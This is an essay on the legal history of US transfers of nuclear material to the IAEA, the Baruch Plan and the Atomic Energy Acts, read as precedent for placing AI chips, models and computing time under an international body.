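# US supply of nuclear materials and technology to the IAEA as a legal precedent for pooling AI assets

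## Background: nuclear supply to an international agency and the AI question

On 11 May 1959, in Vienna, the United States agreed to make 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction in power stations and bombs, available to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments had signed the agency's founding treaty less than three years earlier, to promote the civilian use of atomic energy and to keep the agency's help from serving military ends. The Soviet Union and Britain concluded agreements the same day for 50 and 20 kilograms, so the American share was nearly 99 percent of the total. The United States also promised to match whatever other members made available before July 1960. The IAEA's *Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials to the Agency* (1959) contains all three agreements.

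The pledge is a rare case of a leading power agreeing, under its own legislation, to make the key input of a dangerous technology available to an international body. An international AI project would require the same legal step, because some state would have to hand over chips, models or expertise. Comparisons between AI and nuclear energy were common in the autumn of 2026. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cited nuclear weapons as a global risk that governments had already learned to govern. A candidate for UN secretary-general wanted AI regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The sitting secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to set up a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for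 independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). These were appeals for regulation, whereas the 1959 agreement dealt with the transfer of assets, which is narrower and legally more concrete.

### Enriched uranium and the need for inspection

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes gaseous diffusion, the method American plants used through the Cold War. Operators turned the uranium into a gas and pumped it through porous membranes. Molecules containing uranium-235 were slightly lighter and passed through faster, and after hundreds of stages the gas reached the desired concentration. Nearly all commercial reactors today run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. Uranium above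 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is typically at 90 percent or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

Reactor fuel and bomb material are therefore the same substance at different stages of enrichment. Ordinary fuel makes a poor explosive because too much of it is needed. The lower the share of uranium-235, the more uranium a chain reaction needs, and a weapon soon becomes too large to deliver, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. But a state with an enrichment plant can enrich low-enriched uranium further. Even the 20 percent line is disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists points to independent analysis suggesting that uranium enriched to a little below 20 percent could be used directly in a weapon.

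The IAEA now uses a measure called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium. The agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already used both figures (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The measure is younger than the 1959 agreement, but it gives a sense of scale. The American pledge of 5,000 kilograms of contained uranium-235 equals about 67 significant quantities if the uranium is low-enriched and 200 if it is highly enriched. These figures count only the uranium-235 inside the material, so the total weight of uranium would be 25 tonnes at 20 percent enrichment and 125 tonnes at 4 percent.

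Reactors open another route to a bomb. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki weapon. Supply and inspection went together because a supplier who wanted its uranium to stay in civilian hands had to track both what went into the reactor and what came out. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, a state that receives material for an agency project must promise not to use it for any military purpose. It must also accept safeguards, which are accounts and inspections used to check that the state keeps its promise. The Statute's term "special fissionable material" covers both plutonium and enriched uranium, and US law has a nearly identical category, "special nuclear material".

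### From the wartime programme to the 1959 agreement

David Fischer's *History of the IAEA* covers most of the events below. Fischer worked for the agency from its preparatory stage in 1957 and later became an assistant director general, so his account is an insider's, though not an uncritical one.

- 1942–1945: The United States, with decisive help from British and refugee scientists, built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project and used it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.
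- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to a UN commission. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activities. The talks ended in 1949 without agreement.
- July 1946: Congress adopted the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also known as the McMahon Act, which was meant to preserve the American monopoly.
- August 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear device. Britain followed in October 1952.
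- 8 December 1953: President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech.
- August 1954: Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which opened civilian nuclear energy to private firms and set conditions for supplying other countries.
- 26 October 1956: Seventy states signed the IAEA Statute.
- 28 August 1957: The International Atomic Energy Agency Participation Act became law. It governs American membership and authorised the first supply of material.
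- 11 May 1959: The United States and the agency signed their agreement in Vienna.

In eleven years, American policy went from withholding nuclear materials and technology to supplying them. Fischer writes that by 1953 the monopoly the McMahon Act protected no longer existed, and American companies had begun to fear losing markets to the British and the Canadians. Policymakers had also concluded that it was too late to verify that neither side was hiding weapons or fissile material, which removed the basis for complete nuclear disarmament.

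### What Eisenhower proposed and what the agency became

In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the nuclear knowledge several nations then held would in time reach others, "possibly all others". He asked the governments principally involved, including the Soviet Union, to begin jointly contributing uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new agency under the United Nations, "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence". He expected the first contributions to be small. The agency would store and guard the material in what he called a bank. More importantly, it would allot the material to peaceful uses such as agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. He saw it as a great advantage that governments could start before agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection.

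Eisenhower said he was prepared to submit to Congress any plan that met four aims, rather than offer the material on his own authority. The plan had to encourage research into peaceful uses and give the researchers all the material they needed; "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles"; show people everywhere that the great powers put human aspirations ahead of armaments; and open a new channel for talks.

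The boldest aim was to shrink the stockpiles. Fischer's *Looking back* (1987) describes the idea as drawing down American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. A freeze on new production, monitored by the agency, would follow in time. It is hard to tell how firmly Washington held to this aim. In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet foreign minister in a note that the proposal "was not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". Yet in 1956 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the conference on the Statute that he hoped the agency would divert important amounts of material from bomb arsenals. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had advised the American side in the negotiations, quote both statements in *Atoms for Peace* (1957).

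The stockpiles grew instead. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal went from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. He calls the drawdown a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had made the political decision to reduce their arsenals. The Soviet offer of 50 kilograms supports his view. Moscow was still short of fissile material and had no reason to give up much of it.

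Much of the basis for the rest of the plan had also disappeared by 1957. Competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had thought, and there was a glut of nuclear material, so a store of it would have found few customers. The agency had no safeguards system and nothing to apply one to. Eisenhower had also foreseen a clearing-house for nuclear information, but a UN conference at Geneva in 1955 had already revealed almost all the secrets of the technology. These circumstances, all described in Fischer's article, explain why the agency that opened in Vienna had a narrower task than the one in the speech. It was to promote peaceful uses, arrange supplies for members that asked for them, and check that its assistance did not further any military purpose. The word "bank" survived, but in the IAEA's *Supply of Nuclear Materials*, an account of the 1959 signing, it refers to aiding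 the flow of materials between member states and no longer to emptying arsenals.

Some critics thought even this went too far. The British commentator Leonard Beaton wrote in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why the owners of nuclear weapons would spread the industry needed to make them. Fischer answers that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the choice was whether it spread with or without controls. He adds that countries' own sense of their security determined which of them built bombs, not American secrecy or later export controls. His reply is persuasive for a technology that several countries had already mastered, but less so where the giver is well ahead and the transfer itself would close the gap. A government asked to share its most advanced AI could be in that position.

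### AI assets, pooling and the meaning of precedent

"AI assets" here means the chips, computing time, model weights, code, training methods, data and skilled staff that a developer needs to build or run advanced AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. "Pooling" means placing the assets of several states or firms under the ownership or direction of one international body, or sharing their use through it. This can range from a jointly owned laboratory to a promise of computing time on machines that stay where they are.

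AI assets differ from uranium in who owns them and, for model weights, in how easily they can be copied. The AEC, a federal agency, owned and ran the American nuclear programme, so in 1959 the government was promising something it owned. In late 2026 the leading US models belong to private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the federal government has no title to transfer. A kilogram of uranium that leaves an American store is no longer there, and an inspector can weigh it on arrival. Chips are similar, but a supplier of model weights keeps the original, and the recipient can copy what it receives. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), thinks an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. That is a serious objection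 to pooling weights but a weaker one to pooling computing time, which a supplier can switch off.

The IAEA supply is an example of what Congress has authorised and how it did so. It is not a precedent in the sense lawyers usually mean, a court decision that later courts must follow, and it gives no president or agency any power over AI. The *International Atomic Energy Agency Participation Act* (1957) dealt only with special nuclear material and limited the quantity to 5,000 kilograms of contained uranium-235 plus the matching amount. Anything beyond that needed a further decision by Congress. The example provides working legal clauses and evidence that American legislators once accepted an arrangement of this kind.

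Four questions help determine how far those clauses could apply to AI. The answers can vary independently, since a government may give up ownership of an asset but still restrict its use, or keep ownership but let others run it.

1. Who holds title, that is, legal ownership as distinct from possession or a right of use? For AI the answer will often be a company, and for staff the question makes no sense at all.
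2. Who may authorise the transfer? For uranium it was Congress, with the AEC acting inside the limits Congress had set.
3. On what terms does the transfer take place? Price, quantity, form, permitted purpose and duration all belong here.
4. What control does the giver keep afterwards? It may rely on inspection, on its votes in the international body, on reports to its own legislature, or on the power to refuse the next delivery.

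## The Baruch Plan: international ownership of atomic energy

Thirteen years before the Vienna agreement, the United States proposed that an international body own or control the world's uranium and run every plant that could turn it into a bomb, including American plants. This went much further than the later pledge of 5,000 kilograms. The idea came out of two months of work in early 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes had appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the analysis to five consultants. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, led the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied the physics. The other three were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey telephone company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer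 and colleagues, is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Within three months it became official American policy, with changes.

### Why inspection would fail on its own

The consultants first considered a treaty banning atomic weapons, policed by inspectors, but unanimously abandoned the idea. Many of the steps toward building a power station are also steps toward building a bomb, so an inspector who found a plant enriching uranium would still have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. Inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers, in a field where methods kept changing. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, and doubted that able people would want the job. They also expected friction when foreign officials questioned scientists, and probably students, about where they worked.

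Their main objection was political. Governments that may lawfully run dangerous plants will compete and suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion gives them a motive to cheat. The remedy was to change what was lawful. If only an international agency may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the law, and nobody has to prove what the ore is for. International ownership was mainly meant to make verification easier, because inspectors would look for plants that should not exist at all instead of having to judge the intentions behind lawful ones.

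The argument relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction and that rich deposits were few. The consultants conceded that protection would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could have come from clay or iron. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and sat on Acheson's committee, told a meeting in August 1946 that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge enrichment processes inside a large American factory, according to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946). The consultants had claimed only that a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to hide, so protection depended mostly on controlling the ore.

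### What the Authority would own, run and license

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, any of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from either. Dangerous activities would go to the Authority, while the rest would stay open to states and firms, mostly under licence.

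| Activity | Role of the Authority | Role of states and firms |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium ore | Owns deposits or controls them by lease; does all mining and refining; owns the stocks | Buy small amounts for existing commercial uses |
| Enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors | Builds, owns and runs them | Use the by-product heat and electricity |
| Research on atomic explosives | Holds the sole right | None |
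| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | Reviews designs, issues licences, leases the fuel, inspects often | Build and run them |
| Small research reactors | Issues licences, leases the fuel, inspects lightly | Build and run them |
| Radioactive tracers for science and medicine | Produces some | Produce and use them |

"Denatured" fuel meant plutonium or uranium-235 treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a difficult separation. The consultants thought a state diverting the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. This part of the plan was weak because, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a historical study written partly with AI in mind, reactor fuel with no dangerous use is not technically possible, though people believed in it at the time. The nearest real equivalent, low-enriched uranium,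 is only a partial barrier to making weapons.

The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors while keeping title to it, and the lease would give its staff a right to enter the reactor buildings. The Authority would deal with governments, which would deal with their own firms. If its staff suspected a secret plant elsewhere, the Authority would have to show grounds to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to grant access. The consultants did not settle the financial terms, including how to compensate the owners of ore and what to charge for fuel.

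Legal ownership would not stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil, and the consultants did not think a UN guard could either. They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. In 1946 the main production plants, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. Balancing them across countries therefore meant building dangerous plants in countries that had none, a serious drawback in a plan meant to stop the spread of bombs.

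### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission ("the UN commission" below, to keep it apart from the American AEC). In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority and the division between dangerous and safe activities, but he put punishment at the centre. He listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

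- illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for one
- seizure of a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilful interference with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

The consultants had mainly promised other states early warning. Baruch thought that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left too little time for long debate. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block punishment. Baruch therefore insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though he limited this demand to atomic energy.

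In a memorandum about a talk with Oppenheimer that April, Baruch's associate John Hancock recorded a doubt that Americans would readily launch an atomic attack to punish a foreign state for breaking the rules.

Baruch was also vaguer about ownership. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, and said the exact arrangement would depend on the type of deposit. He wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private and corporate relationships. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as a shift of mining and refining to private industry. Baruch did not go quite that far in the speech, since he left the arrangement open and still required the Authority to own whatever the main production plants made. The change matters legally because an international body can control a mine by contract or licence while a company keeps title,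 whereas taking ownership of the mine raises the question of compensation.

### When the United States would have given up its assets

Baruch set no dates for the American concessions. Once a control system was in effective operation and punishments were in place, bomb production would stop, the treaty would govern what happened to existing bombs, and the Authority would receive full know-how for producing atomic energy. National control of other activities would pass to the Authority in stages.

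The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gives the fullest account of the likely order. The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then take over production plants, and finally explosives. Information would be shared in stages over the same period. Members of the UN commission would get enough theory to judge the proposals, and the Authority, once created, would get most of the remaining science. It would receive industrial know-how before it took over production, and the design of the bomb only at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five. The consultants openly acknowledged that the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed midway, because American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition.

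In private, the American commitment to destroy its bombs was looser still. At the August meeting between Baruch's delegation and American military representatives, Admiral Turner observed that the United States had made no definite promise to do so, although the public seemed to think it had. Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. General Kenney wanted the Military Staff Committee, a UN body of officers from the five permanent members of the Security Council, to certify that each stage was complete. He wanted this because it would preserve a veto, although Baruch had asked the Soviet Union two months earlier to give up its veto over punishment for violations.

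According to the Department of State notes, the group also discussed holding the bombs in common, with the United States keeping a stockpile in trust for the UN or a UN force taking physical possession. General Cabell raised the idea of dividing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone. Others objected that a great power could veto the assembly, and that a deterrent that takes time to assemble would not serve its purpose. Delay is a problem for any scheme that splits a dangerous asset among several holders if the asset is also meant for emergencies.

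### The Soviet reply and the vote

On 19 June 1946, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal that did not include any international ownership. A telegram signed by Smith (1946) quotes his proposal for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, states would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own domestic laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would monitor compliance, both under a Security Council where the veto still applied.

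In December the UN commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, congratulates Baruch on the proposal's acceptance by the commission. The difference matters because the commission could only recommend. Its proposals still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and then to national governments for ratification.

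### Why it failed

The clearest cause of the plan's failure is that each government asked the other to make concessions first, which is evident from the two proposals without guessing at motives. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a uranium survey at the outset, while the United States kept making bombs until the system worked. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn partway through, having given up little. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before any authority controlled the raw material.

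The dispute over the veto received more attention but probably mattered less. If the agreement had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and a majority vote would not have made that threat safer to carry out. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historian Gregg Herken, call the veto "probably strategically worthless".

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had of agreement and, like Moscow, was negotiating for propaganda. The August notes partly support this. Hancock said the delegation had no intention of compromising on basic principles. Groves wanted patient, open talks so that, if the Russians refused, the world and American scientists would support whatever the United States did next. Yet the same men spent much of the afternoon discussing who would certify the stages and what should happen to the bombs,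 which suggests that at least some of them took the talks seriously.

The Digital Archive's document collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable. Most of the documents from Stalin's own files concern the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. They are therefore better evidence of how Moscow handled the end of the talks than of what it might have accepted in June.

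Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined": mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers' interests clashed around the world, and their expectations of a deal were far apart. That seems right, but when several obstacles would each have been enough, we cannot tell from the failure which of them would sink a similar plan between other governments.

They acknowledge this problem. Because the case is a single observation, they draw their lessons more from decisions along the way than from the result. The most encouraging lesson is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 a catastrophic war had just ended, governments were already founding new international bodies, and prestigious scientists were campaigning for control. Less encouragingly,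 the support was "tenuous and cynical", secrecy was an obstacle, and policy emerged more through muddle than strategy. They think support from people who care mainly about national power may be crucial, which fits how carefully both versions of the plan protected the American lead.

They are also cautious about AI because private firms lead its development, it is already spread through the economy, and its supply chain looks harder to control without disrupting industry. A state with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate gains little from more, but they see no obvious point at which a state would stop benefiting from more AI capability. In 2021 they described AI as more open than the heavily guarded nuclear programme. That contrast is now weaker because leading American companies keep their most valuable model weights and training methods secret.

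### The treaty and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Baruch made his offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes". Governments had to ratify a charter before the Authority could exist, and in the United States that required going to Congress. Congress was then finishing a law that took the opposite approach. At a June news conference, Truman endorsed every provision of Baruch's proposal and said that the Senate's atomic energy bill "suited me exactly". He signed the resulting Act on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

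Truman had seen early on that the two policies had to fit together. In a letter of 1 February to Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, which the Truman Library (1946) reproduces, he asked that the new domestic commission be able to carry out any international agreements "at once". Congress met the request in section 8, printed in Udell (1976), in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*. It has three parts:

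1. An "international arrangement" is a treaty that the Senate has approved or an international agreement that Congress has approved, for as long as it is in full force. A president could therefore seek either two-thirds of the Senate or ordinary majorities in both houses, but could not act alone.
2. Where the Act, or anything the AEC does under it, conflicts with a later arrangement of this kind, the conflicting part is "of no further force or effect". Congress would not have to repeal the Act clause by clause.
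3. The AEC must give "maximum effect" to the policies contained in the arrangement.

This was a standing promise that domestic controls would give way to an international system if legislators approved one. It did not authorise any transfer by itself, because it set no quantity, price or recipient. A treaty would have had to specify those terms.

Until then, other parts of the Act restricted what the United States could share with other countries. The Act gave the AEC title to all "fissionable material", the 1946 term for plutonium and enriched uranium, but forbade it to distribute any to a foreign government. Section 10 barred the exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive use had been established. A joint resolution has to pass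 both houses and normally goes to the president for signature. Congress thus kept for itself the judgment of whether safeguards worked. Disclosing secret data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

Section 10's ban on disclosure was hard to reconcile with the plan. Congress wanted effective safeguards before information was shared, but the consultants had insisted that the Authority would need scientific information as soon as it existed, well before its safeguards could be effective. They warned that releasing information too cautiously might prevent the Authority from ever coming into being. By the Act's wording, a ratified treaty that required earlier disclosure would have overridden the ban, because section 8 gave such a treaty precedence over any conflicting provision. No control treaty followed, so the ban remained in force and in practice the Act became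 a secrecy law.

### The plan as a precedent

The Baruch Plan provides no legal authority for a transfer. The Senate never voted on a treaty, the Authority was never created, and no mines, plants, bombs or uranium were transferred. The plan also does not show that Congress would have agreed to a transfer, and the restrictions of August 1946 give some reason to doubt it. As a president's offer at the UN, the plan is evidence of what an administration was prepared to propose, on conditions that it largely controlled.

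Section 8 is a better precedent than the plan it was meant to serve, because Congress enacted it. A legislature that wanted strict domestic control over AI assets but also wanted to leave room for an international body could likewise prohibit transfers now and provide that a later arrangement with legislative approval overrides the prohibition. The plan is still useful for its designs, especially the lease under which the Authority would keep title to the fuel while governments used it, and the rule that makes an unlicensed operation illegal whatever its purpose. Both designs depended on a scarce physical input that inspectors could trace, and advanced chips are closer to such an input than model weights are.

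## The US laws that authorised transfers to the agency

Strauss read Eisenhower's (1956) *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute* to the delegates when the conference on the IAEA Statute closed in New York on 26 October 1956. In it, Eisenhower promised to ask the Senate to approve the Statute and to ask Congress for authority to transfer special nuclear material to the agency. He also pledged the 5,000 kilograms and the matching amount that later went into law.

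American law treated joining the agency and supplying it as separate matters, so the president needed authority for each. Joining required a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governed the supply of uranium and set rules on who owned the material, who could receive it and what the president had to do before a transfer. None of those rules clearly covered an international agency.

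### Government title to the material

Section 52 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made all special nuclear material under American jurisdiction the property of the United States, including any produced in future. The AEC managed it as the government's agent. Congress found that government title was essential to defence and security for as long as the material was in the country.

Private bodies could use the material but not own it. A university or power company could hold enriched uranium under an AEC licence, but every licence had to state that title remained with the United States. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could take the material back. The government also owned any plutonium that a company lawfully made in its own licensed reactor, and paid the company a "fair price" for producing it.

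Section 41 gave the AEC ownership of the plants that produced special nuclear material, except for licensed plants and for research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. It also required the president to decide in writing, at least once a year, how much material to produce and how much to release for distribution at home and abroad. In February 1956 Eisenhower offered 20,000 kilograms to friendly nations, the same amount he had allocated for civilian use within the United States. The 5,000 kilograms later pledged to the agency came out of that offer and did not add to it.

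The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. This requirement did not apply to enriched uranium in 1957 because no private party owned any, so the government did not have to persuade a company to sell or have a court value the material. Section 52 provided for just compensation only in the unusual case where the AEC newly classified a privately owned substance as special nuclear material.

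Section 55 now lets the government requisition special nuclear material and pay just compensation, but that power did not exist in 1957. The version Congress passed in 1954 only let the AEC buy or otherwise acquire such material outside the United States. The AEC could requisition things private parties were allowed to own, such as uranium ore and production plants, and had to pay just compensation for both.

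Congress repealed section 52 in August 1964 and ended any government title that rested solely on it, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The notes in the Code's *Special Nuclear Material* show that the same law added the requisition power to section 55. The government needed this power because it would no longer own all the material and might have to get some back from private owners. The legal position of privately owned AI assets is closer to that of uranium after 1964, because a government would have to buy, license or requisition them before transferring them.

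### Who could receive material

The AEC owned the uranium, but the law restricted where the agency could send it. Section 57 made it illegal for anyone else to export special nuclear material, and it barred the AEC from distributing any for use outside American jurisdiction except under section 54. In its 1954 form, section 54 was a single sentence that allowed the AEC to supply "any nation" that had an agreement for cooperation with the United States.

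Agreements for cooperation were already common by the time the Statute was ready. Eisenhower told the 1956 conference that the United States had agreements with 37 of the nations represented there and was negotiating with 14 more. But the Act defined an agreement for cooperation as one with another nation or a regional defence organisation, and the IAEA was neither. The Act's definition of "person" was broader and included foreign governments and any "other entity". On a plain reading, the ban in section 57 therefore covered supplying the agency, and the exception in section 54 did not apply. This gave Eisenhower good reason to ask Congress to amend the Act, and may have made an amendment necessary.

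### The procedure in section 123

Section 123 set out what had to happen before the AEC could cooperate with a recipient. The current version, in the U.S. Code, contains nine separate requirements for most agreements and a longer review, but the version in force in 1957 was short:

1. The AEC sent the president a proposed agreement with its recommendation. The agreement had to state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation. The recipient had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed security safeguards, that it would not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and that the material would not go to unauthorised persons or leave its jurisdiction except as the agreement specified.
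2. The president approved the agreement and determined in writing that carrying it out would promote the common defence and security and would not put them at "unreasonable risk".
3. The agreement, with the president's determination, went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses. It then had to wait for 30 days while Congress was in session. Days on which either house had adjourned for more than three days did not count.

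The agreement did not need a vote of approval from Congress. Members who objected had a month to question officials, put pressure on the AEC or pass a law to stop it, though the president could veto that law. Only days when Congress was sitting counted, so the president could not use a long recess to avoid its scrutiny. This left the president to judge the risk of supplying material, which the 1946 Act had banned outright.

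The drafters evidently expected the recipient to keep the material. A government can promise that uranium will not leave its jurisdiction because it has a territory and a police force. The IAEA has neither, and it wanted the material in order to pass it on. The words "except as specified in the agreement for cooperation" solved this problem, because an agreement with the agency could list the onward transfers that the United States would accept. The guarantee against military use was harder to adapt. The agency could give that guarantee, but could honour it only if the states that ended up with the uranium made the same promise and let someone check. An international body that distributed AI models or computing time to its members would have the same difficulty, because it would depend on them to keep its promise.

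### International arrangements and the "atomic pool"

The 1954 Act also kept, with small changes, the 1946 Act's rule that an approved "international arrangement" would override domestic controls. Section 121 nullified provisions that conflicted with such an arrangement, and section 122 required the AEC to give "maximum effect" to the arrangement's policies.

Congress added that an agreement for cooperation did not count as an international arrangement. Without this exclusion, an administration could have argued that Congress had "approved" a section 123 agreement by letting the 30 days run out, and that the agreement overrode the Act.

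Once the United States ratified the IAEA Statute, the Statute was a treaty and therefore an international arrangement. The AEC then had to give as much effect as possible to the Statute's policies, including the rule against military use, in its nuclear work. Section 121 had much less effect, because it overrode the Act only where the Act conflicted with an international arrangement, and the Statute let members decide whether to supply anything. ProQuest's *Eighty-Fifth Congress*, a historical summary of the session, describes the treaty as authorising members to make fissionable material available at their discretion. A domestic limit on quantities did not conflict with the Statute, since the Statute required no quantity. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, a treaty would have obliged the United States to hand over its plants, and the same clause would have overridden much of the Act.

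Section 124, headed "International atomic pool", came closest to a general authority for pooling. It authorised the president to enter into an international arrangement with a group of nations on nonmilitary uses of atomic energy, and then to cooperate with the group in most of the ways the Act allowed with a single nation. This cooperation could cover special nuclear material, uranium ore, radioactive by-products, the export of reactors and other facilities, and secret data on peaceful uses. The section set no limit on amounts, and it is still in the U.S. Code almost word for word.

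The authorisation had three conditions. The purpose had to be nonmilitary. The arrangement had to be a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress, so the president could negotiate a pool but could not bring one into effect alone. The cooperation also needed a section 123 agreement, which required a written determination and a 30-day wait.

It is unclear whether section 124 allowed Eisenhower to supply the agency without any further law. Congress passed it less than nine months after his "Atoms for Peace" speech, probably with his proposal in mind, and a ratified Statute would have been an arrangement with a group of nations. But the section referred the president back to section 54, which then mentioned only nations. The agency was also a legal body separate from its members, so a supply contract with it was not obviously cooperation with the group. Eisenhower did not rely on section 124.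 He had already promised in 1956 to ask Congress for specific authority, which it granted in 1957. The new law named both the agency and "any group of nations" and put the same limit on both. After that, section 124 could not support a transfer of enriched uranium in amounts that Congress had not authorised.

### The Senate and the IAEA Statute

Eisenhower sent the Statute to the Senate on 22 March 1957. By then 80 states had signed it. In his covering message, *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute* (Eisenhower, 1957), he assured senators that the United States would provide fissionable material for agency projects only as the safeguards system came into effect, and that it had no obligation to disclose secret information to the agency. He thought the method of choosing the agency's Board of Governors would protect American interests. He also saw "reasonable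 assurance" that states excluded from the UN, which mainly meant communist China, would not be admitted.

Despite these assurances, prompt ratification still met resistance in the Senate. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957), by Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, records a White House meeting on 2 May about this resistance. Strauss replied to each of the opponents' arguments, and the president added a point about China.

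| Opponents' argument | Administration's reply |
|---|---|
| The treaty is a "give away" | It is not |
| It will enable other countries to develop atomic weapons | They will develop them anyway, and the treaty provides a way to start inspection |
| Communist China could join | The United States can leave at any time on due notice; China would have to accept inspection to get in |
| The agency is unnecessary because the United States has bilateral agreements | These cover only some countries of the free world, and many countries are not subject to inspection |
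| Soviet satellite states could obtain American material | The United States can direct its contributions to countries with which it has bilateral treaties |
| Members could later amend the treaty against American interests | An amendment needs a two-thirds vote, could bind the United States only if it ratified, and would leave it free to withdraw |

The list of objections comes from the administration, so the opponents might have put their case more forcefully. Even so, some of the replies are weak. Strauss simply denied the accusation of a giveaway. Congress answered it better that August by requiring the AEC to charge for the material.

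Strauss's replies about bilateral agreements and satellite states are also in tension. He argued that the agency was needed because the United States did not have agreements with every country, then reassured senators that American uranium could go only to countries that had them. If the United States followed that policy strictly, the agency would bring American fuel to no new countries, and its main benefit to Washington would be inspection. Inspection may well have been enough to justify the treaty, since Strauss cited it in several answers. But it is a narrower case than Eisenhower had made in public, where he stressed the benefits for underdeveloped nations.

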